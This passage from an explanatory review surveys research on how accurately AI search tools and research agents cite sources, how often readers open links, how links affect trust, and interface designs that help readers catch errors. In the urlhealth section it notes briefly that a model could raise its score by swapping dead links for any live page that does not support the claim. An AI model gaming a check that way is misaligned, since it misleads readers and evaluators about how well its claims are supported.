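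The scores may also rest on fewer questions than the 130 the paper describes. Some published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30 or a multiple of 30, so each model in the comparison may have answered only 30. If so, differences of a few points between models mean little, although the gap between 77% and 39% probably isn't due to chance alone.

#### More searching, fewer supported claims

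Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools, such as search. With a limit of two uses, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's links passed the fact check, compared with 45.9% at ten and 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, meaning percentage points. Links worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time throughout.

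The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more sources is more likely to mix up which fact came from which. That would be a serious problem for products that advertise the number of sites they search. But the fall could also come from sentences that draw on two or three sources, which are probably more common in reports based on many sources. As noted earlier, such a sentence can fail on every link even when the pages support it together. The paper doesn't give the number of links per sentence or citations at each search level, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

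#### Dead and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked only whether the links open. They call a link that fails to open *stale* if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has a copy, which shows that the page once existed. If the archive has no copy, they call the link *hallucinated*, meaning that the model probably invented the address.

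The researchers gave 100 research questions to ten systems that search the web. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which cited 113 addresses per question, did worst on both counts. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, compared with 5% to 9% for the ordinary search models, but most of the agent's dead links were stale, meaning that the page had once existed. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so all their failed links were apparently invented. This suggests that those models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results, but the researchers couldn't see inside the systems to confirm it.

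Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high. A real page counts as invented if it has since disappeared and the archive never saved it.

The researchers built a simple remedy for this problem, a small tool called urlhealth that checks whether an address opens and whether the archive has a copy. They let three models use it to correct their own citations on 435 questions.

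| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The "after" column leaves out the 10% to 20% of addresses that the tool couldn't classify, often because a site blocks automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. The paper isn't fully consistent here, because it also gives 1.8% as the share of GPT-5.1's final addresses that were probably invented. Smaller models may benefit less, since GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected.

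A working link may not support the claim it is cited for. A model that replaces a dead link with any live page on the same subject will improve its score on this test, and Rao and colleagues didn't check whether the new pages supported the claims. In the PwC test, GPT-5.4's links all worked, but fewer than half passed the fact check.

#### Where the errors come from

Many research agents are teams of agents that pass notes to one another. A *searcher* summarises web pages, a *researcher* combines the summaries into notes with links, and an *orchestrator* writes or assembles the final report. A wrong link may enter at any of these steps. Hirsch and colleagues developed a method to identify the step and applied it to the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2026.

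They judge each agent only by what it received. For a given sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) goes through the following questions:

1. Do the agent's inputs support the sentence? If not, the agent made something up.
2. Do they still support it after the removal of every input that has no link? If not, the agent relied on material without a source.
3. Does the sentence have a link? If not, the agent dropped it.
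4. Do the sentence's own links cover all the evidence? If not, some are missing.

To find where a bad sentence in the final report came from, the method first checks the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passes, the method checks the agent that supplied the evidence, and so on.

The table shows how often each agent made a mistake on sampled sentences, and how well the links in the finished reports worked.

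| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher did much worse because it merged all the documents a search returned, so reviewers have reason to start with the sentences that combine several sources.

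In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 30% of its errors were inventions, and the rest were citation faults. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, 95% of the final errors were inventions, often an exact statistic attached to a page that doesn't contain it. MS-Agent sometimes cited a reporter's note by its internal number, but readers can't open the note.

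The orchestrator's share of the blame is partly a result of the method, which works backward from the end and stops at the first failing agent it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its link, only the orchestrator is blamed. The researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, so this could happen often.

Hirsch and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 50 sentences, and the verdicts matched on 76% of them. The two people who first labelled each sentence agreed with each other about as well as the judge agreed with the final human labels (kappas of 0.71 and 0.62). The main results come from 20 questions per system, so the rates are rough.

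The researchers then tried two small changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from single pages instead of the researcher agent's notes. The other added a one-sentence instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 64.5% to just under 70%, and neither lowered the quality score of the reports. The standard errors on the 50 questions were three to four points, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, the added instruction may help as much as redesigning what the agents pass on.

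### Legal and medical tools

Legal research tools search databases of real cases and statutes, which should make invented references rare. In *Hallucination-free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each gave hallucinated answers to 17% to 33% of questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The measure therefore includes both false answers with good links and true answers with bad links, so it can't be converted into citation recall. Xu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that better source material doesn't eliminate errors.

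Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for answers to medical questions, and describe it in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They found that between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Xu and colleagues repeat this range as a share of statements rather than of responses, which would be a much worse result, because a single unsupported statement is enough to keep a response from being fully supported. If each statement in a ten-statement response had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 65% of such responses would not be fully supported.

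Later audits of health answers had mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' audit, Health had the highest share of supported claims of all 19 categories. But when Rao and colleagues put 2,177 expert questions from 32 fields to three models, medicine was among the fields with the most dead links. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of the links in medical answers didn't open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The medical figures were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, a doctor checking an answer may be unable to open about one link in six, even if every claim is right.

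### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The audits give percentages that look alike but measure different things.

| Audit | What the percentage counts | Judge | What the judge compared it with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences (recall) or links (precision) | 34 crowd workers | The sentence's own links | Answers from February and March 2023 |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Answers that name an article | The researchers | The known original article | Test in February 2025 |
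| Xu and colleagues | Claims | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | All pages cited in the summary, except social media | Answers from March and April 2026 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairings of a sentence and a link | An unnamed judge model | The one linked page, possibly cut short | Published May 2026 |
| Rao and colleagues | Web addresses | A program | Whether the page opens or the archive has a copy | Published 2026 |
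| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | GPT-5 mini | The sentence's own links, as saved in the agent's log | Published 2026 |

Even a single set of verdicts can produce very different failure rates. All the following figures come from the audit of AI Overviews.

| What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% of claims |
| A page contradicts the claim, or the pages conflict | 4.1% of claims |
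| Either of those, or no page mentions the claim | 11.0% of claims |
| Any of those, or the support is only vague | 15.4% of claims |
| The summary has at least one claim that fails by the 11.0% standard | 58.1% of summaries |

A company that wanted to defend the product could quote 2.7%, and a critic could quote 58.1%. Both figures would be correct.

The gap between Google's 11% and the 23% to 61% of links that failed the fact check for the leading research agents therefore doesn't show that Google's summaries are several times more reliable. Google's claims had eight pages that might support them, while each of the agents' links had to support a sentence alone. Vague support passed in the audit of Google's summaries, while uncertain results counted as failures in the audit of the agents. The agents also had harder questions. All these differences favour Google's summaries. The summaries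 may still be more accurate, but the two audits aren't enough to tell.

The same caution applies to comparisons over time. Links fully supported 51.5% of sentences in 2023, and 89% of claims in Google's summaries were consistent with their sources in 2026. Some of this difference is probably real, because models and search have improved. But the method also affects the score, since the same five claims in the outage summary score 20% by the 2023 method and 80% by the 2026 one.

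Comparisons within one audit are safer because every system answers the same questions and has the same judge. A fair measure of progress would apply the same rule and judge to saved answers from both years. Liu et al. and Xu et al. have published their data, but many of the pages that the 2023 systems cited will have changed or disappeared.

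## Whether readers open the links, and what links do to trust

A link can help a reader catch an error only if somebody opens it. People rarely open links in ordinary searches, but they do so more often when they have to get an answer right.

### How often people open links

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center recorded the ordinary web browsing of 900 US adults, from a panel built to represent the population, throughout March 2025. The participants visited Google search pages 91,121 times. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits to those pages. If the 18% also holds for visits, that is about 160 clicks.

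People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an AI Overview was present, on 8% of pages compared with 15%. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and for each person's habits. However, the researchers did not assign overviews at random, and the searches that produce them may be ones that a short answer can settle.

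The 1% figure is probably too low, because the researchers didn't have the pages that the panel saw. They ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April and compared the page each person visited next with the first three links in the new summary. The pages that Google cites for a search change a lot from day to day, so the count probably missed some clicks. It also left out clicks on a fourth or later source. But even if the true rate were five times as high, people would have opened a source in only 5 visits out of 100.

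Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers gave no instructions about the links. Hovering and clicking rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

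A study of twelve students is enough to show that people may skip the links even when their task is to judge accuracy, but it can't show how common this is. If one student clicked on every answer and the other eleven never did, the click rate would be 8%, so one or two students could account for ChatGPT's 12%. The study is also too small to rank the nine systems.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 online participants difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI model that was wrong half the time. When the response had links, participants opened at least one in 25.8% of cases. Most participants either never opened a link (189 people) or opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them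 (45 people).

Before that experiment, the same researchers had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They opened sources at a rate of 63.8%. They could also ask ChatGPT for sources. Kim and colleagues warn that thinking aloud may change people's behavior.

| Study | Participants | Task | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults | Their own Google searches | Clicked a cited source in 1% of visits |
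| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw links | Rating answers to their own questions | Hovered over a link in 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students | Judging the accuracy of answers | Hovered at most about 22% of the time, clicked at most about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | 308 online participants | Answering difficult questions | Clicked a link in 25.8% of answers that had links |
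| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | 16 people | Answering questions while thinking aloud | Clicked at a rate of 63.8% |

The rates are higher in studies where people had more reason to check, although the studies also differ in participants and in what they counted. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, hovering showed only the address of the page, so the 9.8% includes people who never read the evidence. Of the people who saw five links per answer, 58% hovered over at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw a single link. Some of that difference may come from accidental hovers, since a mouse is more likely to cross one of five numerals than a single one.

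None of these studies looked at people who check documents for a living. An editor who has to approve a summary has more reason to open its links but may still miss errors, since the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors.

### Trust in answers with links

Links can affect readers who never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this on 4,927 people. The sample was meant to represent US adults, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of the population. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In March and April 2024, participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine searches, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules. They were randomly assigned to see the answers with links or the same text without them. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and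 completeness, and the trust score was the average of the five ratings.

Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. The gain in trust is small, less than a tenth of the typical spread in ratings of about 1.2 points. The evidence for it is also weaker than the 0.001 significance level reported in the main table, because that calculation treats each person's nine ratings as independent. The researchers also ran a test that avoids this assumption, reassigning people to groups at random 500 times, and found that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time (p = 0.030).

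According to the paper's abstract, links raise trust even when they are incorrect or invented. Li and Aral tested this by replacing one link in some of the answers, using a broken link in five and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Participants rated the altered answers 0.021 points lower, which could easily be chance. One bad link therefore reduced trust little or not at all, as one would expect if few people open links. The experiment didn't test answers in which every link is bad.

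Ding and colleagues found a larger gain. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 for answers without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The first link added 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations, and the next four together added only 0.07 points.

Their finding about random links is less certain. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they estimate that relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones. The remaining gain of about 0.13 for random links over no links could easily be chance, given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings.

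The gap of 0.27 is hard to explain. Each link appeared as a numeral, so participants couldn't tell a random link from a relevant one without hovering over it. They hovered on about one answer in ten, so hovering could account for the whole gap only if it lowered the ratings of those answers by nearly three points. Yet the answers whose random links they checked still averaged 7.55. The people who got random links may have been less generous raters. If so, the 0.39 for relevant links is uncertain too, because two groups of this size could differ by a quarter of a point by chance.

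Both experiments suggest that including links modestly increases trust, but neither gives good evidence that readers can tell good links from bad without opening them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), the layout of the sources had little effect on how credible people found the answers, but those who saw the sources in a sidebar came to agree more with the claims about the topic.

### People who choose to check

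Ding and colleagues also report that trust fell when participants checked the links. Each additional point of trust was associated with a 5.8 percentage point lower probability of checking. But participants chose whether to check, and men, liberals and people in cities hovered over the links more often.

The researchers' theory suggests that distrust came before checking. They use the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer lets a mechanic repair a car unsupervised. A reader who already doubts an answer would then be more likely to look at its links, and would have given it a low rating anyway. People who found a random link didn't rate the next answers significantly lower, which fits this explanation. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants to open the links.

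### When links reduced reliance on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured whether people adopted an answer, and their results are more favourable to links. Theta's answer came with links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
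| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links or an explanation, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding links made people agree more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made them agree more often in both cases. A linked summary resembles the last row because its text supplies the supporting detail. In that row, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points, compared with ten when there was no explanation.

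These results are compatible with the trust experiments, because links helped some people reject wrong answers while making those answers look better justified on average. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43.

Trust ratings can also fall without a significant change in behaviour, so they are a poor guide to what people will do with an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that sets out the evidence for an answer claim by claim. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with this display than with an ordinary interface (an effect of 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly.

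When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still got most questions wrong, although they spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the links closed and 19.5% for those who had no links. Participants chose whether to open the links, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment was also close to a best case. All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so readers could often find the mistake in a wrong answer by checking the linked page. Deployed systems often cite pages that don't support the claim, and some cite pages that repeat a false claim. Kim and colleagues caution that broken or worthless links might even do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

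### When not clicking is reasonable

Few people have time to open every link, and often they don't need to. Opening one is worthwhile if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reader would notice the error in the source, $L$ the loss from believing the claim and $c$ the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes one minute, the reader notices 70% of errors and 11% of claims are wrong, which was the share of failed claims in the audit of Google's AI Overviews. Checking then pays only if believing a wrong claim would cost the reader more than 13 minutes. A wrong television channel for a football match costs less than that, and a wrong drug dose could cost far more.

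A link is also less useful to a reader who knows the subject, because they may spot an error without opening it. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to factual questions 0.37 points more than other answers, and suggest that participants could compare the factual ones with what they already knew.

Readers can usually judge the stakes, but they are much worse at judging which answers are likely to be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened links no more often for wrong answers than for right ones. When there was no explanation, they opened links for 27.9% of wrong answers and 28.2% of right ones. With an explanation, the figures were 22.1% and 25.0%.

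### The few who check

A reader may also leave the links closed because they expect other people to open them. Most readers of an encyclopedia ignore the footnotes, but a reader who follows a bad one can correct the article for everyone else.

Whether this works depends on how many people read the same text. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of opening the link behind a wrong claim and then a 70% chance of noticing the error. The chance that at least one of $N$ readers notices is

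$$1 - (1 - 0.007)^N$$

The chance that at least one reader notices an error is 0.7% with one reader, 50% with a hundred and 99.9% with a thousand. But noticing an error doesn't help other readers unless somebody reports it. If one in twenty of those who notice sends a report, the chance of getting at least one report from a thousand readers is only about 30%. The publisher then still has to fix the claim.

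The argument suits a summary that a newspaper or hospital publishes once for thousands of people. It fits AI search badly because Google almost never shows the same text when somebody repeats a search on another day. Hardly anyone else will see the text in which a reader finds an error, so other people benefit only if the reader reports it and Google uses the report to improve the system. A summary that a manager requests for a single meeting may have no other reader.

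Links might also make the writer more careful. A journalist who names a source for every claim risks embarrassment if even one reader checks. A language model has no reputation to protect, so its developers have to make it careful. They can have it choose source passages before it writes, or train it with a judge that compares claims with their links. Both methods constrain the text even if no reader clicks. But readers give developers little reason to do this, since Li and Aral's participants trusted an answer with a bad link about as much as one with a good link.

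A company that expects audits has a reason to make its links accurate, even though ordinary readers don't pressure it to. A published audit informs far more people than a reader who checks one answer for private use. Liu and colleagues could measure the citation recall and precision of search engines in 2023 only because the engines attached links to their answers.

It is less clear that links improve the writing itself. The *ReportBench* audit found no sign that research tools' cited statements were more accurate than their uncited ones.

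## Ways of showing sources that help readers catch errors

Numbered links require readers to leave the summary to check a claim, and few do. Designers have tried to make checking easier by showing the evidence next to the claim, and some displays also flag claims that seem to lack support.

### What each display leaves to the reader

| Display | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|
| Numbered notes | Open the source, find the passage, read it and compare it with the claim |
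| Source passage highlighted beside the summary | Pick out the words that matter and compare them with the claim |
| Links from single phrases to passages | Compare phrase and passage, and look separately at phrases that have no link |
| Quotation that appears on hovering | Compare it with the claim, and open the source if the context could change its meaning |
| Marks on claims that lack support | Decide whether each mark is right, and check unmarked claims for errors the program missed |
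| Values that software copies from the data | Check that each value belongs in its sentence and that the words around it are right |

A summary might claim that a configuration change caused the shop's outage when line 2 of the report says the change "is the likely cause". With a numbered note, the reader has to find line 2 and then notice the word "likely". If the display highlights line 2 beside the claim, the reader only has to notice "likely". Linking the word "caused" to "is the likely cause" makes the mismatch hard to miss. A program that marked "caused" as a possible error would save the reader the search, but only if it detected the missing hedge.

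None of these displays alone reveals an omission such as the eleven lost orders. Two systems, Traceable Text and PaperTrail, add a view that starts from the source.

### Links from phrases

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links between phrases in a summary and passages in the original medical note. The interface shows the summary and note side by side and gives linked phrases a light blue background. Hovering over "apart from an abnormal heart sound" in the summary highlights the doctor's shorthand for the murmur in the note, and hovering over a passage in the note highlights the matching phrase in the summary.

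GPT-4 made the links by writing the summary, splitting it into claims and matching each claim with a passage. Clinicians reviewed 159 links for ten notes and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong. One of the slightly off links connected "sore throat and cough" to a diagnosis that often, but not always, involves those symptoms. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summaries.

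#### The experiment

The researchers recruited 21 people with a median age of 60, most of them from a university's council of patients and families. The 20 who finished each answered four questions about four notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. Each summary either contradicted the note or went beyond it, and participants had to notice the discrepancy to answer correctly. They had the links for two of the questions but not for the other two. Each question required choosing exactly the right combination from five options, which someone guessing would do about 3% of the time.

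Participants then answered four similar questions about summaries that experts had corrected.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Minutes per question, summaries with errors | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Correct answers, corrected summaries | 90% | 75% |
| Minutes per question, all eight questions | 1.4 | 2.5 |

On the summaries with errors, participants gave 28 correct answers out of 40 with links and 5 out of 40 without. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people. The 15-point difference on the corrected summaries could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

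Participants with links were wrong three times out of ten, and those without links seven times out of eight. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, with no significant difference.

#### How far the result goes

The questions led participants to the faulty part of each summary. In ordinary use, readers must choose which phrases to hover over and may never reach the faulty one. When participants later read their own medical notes with the interface, six started from the summary, and only three of those followed every link. Readers at home would therefore probably catch fewer errors than expected from the 70% result.

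The notes were also short, typically about 300 words. At Brysbaert's rate, reading that much takes a minute and a quarter, though medical shorthand is slower to read. Participants with links took 1.8 minutes per question, so the experiment doesn't show that links help people find errors much faster than reading the source would. That advantage, if it exists, would appear with longer documents. Most participants without links missed the error, so having a short source on the screen isn't enough for people to catch errors reliably.

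Clinicians took far longer to do a thorough check, needing 10 to 25 minutes to review and correct one summary of about 150 words and its links.

Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well founded, and that an easy index into a document may discourage people from reading all of it. Their interface partly remedies this by highlighting every source passage that the summary covers when the reader holds down a key. In the outage report, line 4 would not be highlighted, and a reader might wonder why. Whether people find omissions this way is unknown, because the errors in the experiment were contradictions and additions.

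### Figures the model doesn't type

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, proposed a way to keep a model from miscopying figures. The source has to be structured data, such as a table or a list of named fields. Suppose the shop keeps its outage report like this:

```
outage_start:    09:14
change_time:     09:10
requests_failed: 3%
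orders_lost:     11
```

The model writes its summary with a placeholder, the name of a field in brackets, wherever a value belongs:

```
The outage began at {outage_start}. About {requests_failed} of
requests failed, and the shop lost {orders_lost} orders.
```

Ordinary software then replaces each placeholder with the stored value, giving "The outage began at 09:14. About 3% of requests failed, and the shop lost 11 orders." The model never writes the 11, so it can't miscopy it as 17. The software also records where each value came from, so a reader can hover over the 11 to see its field.

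The model can still choose the wrong field. If it wrote `{change_time}` in the first sentence, the summary would copy 09:10 accurately but give it as the start of the outage. The model can also type a figure directly instead of using a placeholder. The method doesn't constrain the words around the values either, so "only 11 orders" and "a disastrous 11 orders" would both pass.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe 20 basketball games from detailed statistics. Three of the researchers checked the placeholders and judged that more than 99.5% named the right field for their sentence. For comparison, a simple program searched finished text for values from the data and linked each one to a field with that value. It was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because a number like 12 can be one player's points and another's rebounds.

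The method has some drawbacks. When a model names a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined", which happened in at most 4% of texts. The basketball reports matched human-written ones slightly less well than ordinary GPT output did, although short biographies did about as well or better when the models had examples to follow. In a test with obituaries, the texts with placeholders seemed to include slightly less of the available information.

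In a study with human checkers, the references cut the average checking time by 20%. Kambhamettu and colleagues measured a reduction of a third or more, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

The method assumes the data is correct. Somebody has to turn a prose report into fields before the shop can use it, and if they wrongly enter 09:10 as `outage_start`, every later reference to that field will still look correct.

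### Claims matched with claims

*PaperTrail* shows more detail than either of these systems. It is an interface for asking a chatbot about research papers that splits both the answer and the papers into claims. When the reader clicks a claim in the answer, the matching claim from a paper appears with its evidence. Relevant claims from the papers appear on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it leaves them out, and a bar shows how much the answer covers.

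In the experiment, 26 researchers from NASA each did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a more ordinary interface. One task was to improve a 300-word AI draft comparing four papers on Mars exploration. In the other, the draft defended one of the papers against critical reviewers. The ordinary interface showed the exact source text when a participant clicked a sentence, so the experiment compared two ways of showing evidence.

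| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Reliance on the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The differences in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, and the other two were not.

Participants' comments suggest several reasons why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. More than half mentioned time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per job. The system took about 90 seconds on average to answer a question, and one participant called it "excruciatingly slow". Another found the screen too cluttered for a small laptop, with windows that showed only a line or two at a time. Some wanted to read the papers first or to work with papers they already knew. One participant doubted some of the output but judged it "close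 enough to complete the task at hand".

The researchers also suggest that people may have left sentences alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems. If so, a display that makes people trust the model less could still make them less careful.

#### What the edits can't show

The measure of reliance was

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word changes}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

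with common words such as "the" left out of both counts. Someone who found the one wrong figure in a 300-word draft and corrected it would lower the score by less than 0.01. Someone who rewrote half the draft for style and left the figure wrong would lower it by about 0.5. The researchers planted no errors and didn't assess the quality of the edited texts. The result therefore shows that people rewrote about as much with either interface, and it leaves open whether they removed more errors with PaperTrail.

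PaperTrail's matching is also imperfect. In tests on two collections of scientific claims, its extraction step recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. If it misses a claim in a paper, a correct statement in the answer can look unsupported, and the reader can't distinguish that statement from a real error.

### Marks and confidence labels

A program can also mark the doubtful words in a summary. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) presents a method that finds unsupported words in a text and links them to the related part of the source. In its example, the program should mark the word "twenty" in a summary and point to "four to fifteen" in the source. A reader can settle that case quickly because the mark comes with the evidence against the claim.

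Marking correct statements as errors wastes readers' time, and even people do it often. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short AI-written highlights of longer descriptions. Experts then reviewed 20 marks for each type of error and found that in slightly over half, the marked text contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. Links to source passages might have prevented some of these mistakes.

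#### Labels for a whole answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Meta, studied simpler signals that a chatbot can attach to an entire answer. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 US users of AI and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons plus a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing. The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

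On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence signal, the average was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The signal therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between types of indicator.

Once the researchers told participants whether the answer had been right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust fell by 1.4 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

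The answers were screenshots, so participants could not open the sources. The experiment measured first impressions of an answer with source icons and did not test how well people check an answer when they can read the evidence.

The interviews, with people aged 16 to 29, show why a confidence percentage is a poor guide to checking. Some interviewees thought it meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so the user didn't need to. The interviewees preferred sources that opened in place, with an excerpt showing which words the answer relied on.

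In the survey, only 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never verified AI answers. That is hard to reconcile with how seldom people open links while researchers are watching, although some may check by running a new search or asking someone.

### Which citations scholars check

Even reviewers of scientific papers, who have a professional reason to check citations, choose which ones to follow. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203, all of whom had published at a leading conference on AI or human-computer interaction. About 3.5% of the people they contacted completed the survey, so reviewers with an interest in citations may be overrepresented.

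The survey asked about seven uses of a citation, such as giving background, borrowing a method or criticising earlier work. Reviewers reported checking citations of methods most thoroughly. The odds of reporting a higher level of checking were about 3.6 times as high for methods as for background. Reviewers also reported checking citations for comparisons, theory and related work more thoroughly than those for background.

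Reviewers then chose how much of the work to hand to an AI system, on a five-level scale from none to all. They wanted to keep more control over citations of theory and methods, and over criticism of earlier work, than over background citations. In the interviews, one reviewer wanted to personally check the papers that define a study's research gap but would leave background citations to AI.

Fang and colleagues' own example illustrates the risk of leaving background citations to a judge model. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. More than 1,700 publications have cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. By 2017, other researchers had found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter concerned only hospital patients. A sentence saying that addiction is rare could easily pass as background,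 and a judge model that accepts broad matches might approve it.

When asked what makes checking hard, reviewers named lack of time (87.7%), difficulty finding the exact statement in the cited paper (63.1%), mental effort (47.3%) and unfamiliar subjects (43.3%). When they described in their own words the tools they would like, 35.5% wanted help finding the exact passage, 13.8% wanted to see the source by hovering over or clicking the citation, 5.9% wanted marks on weak citations and 2.5% wanted a confidence score or colour code. Because these answers were unprompted, a low figure means only that few reviewers thought of an idea, not that they rejected it.

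### Usefulness, trust, time and errors caught

Researchers have judged these displays by how useful people find them, how much people trust the output, how long checking takes and how many errors people catch. The last two measure whether a display makes a summary checkable.

| Study | Errors caught | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 70% of questions on faulty summaries right with links, 12.5% without | Faster answers, no change in confidence |
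| PaperTrail | Not measured | Lower trust, harder to use, same amount of editing |
| Warren and colleagues | Not measured, only ratings of accuracy | Small effects on first impressions |
| Lin and colleagues (BLIP) | Not counted | Passages rated 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness |

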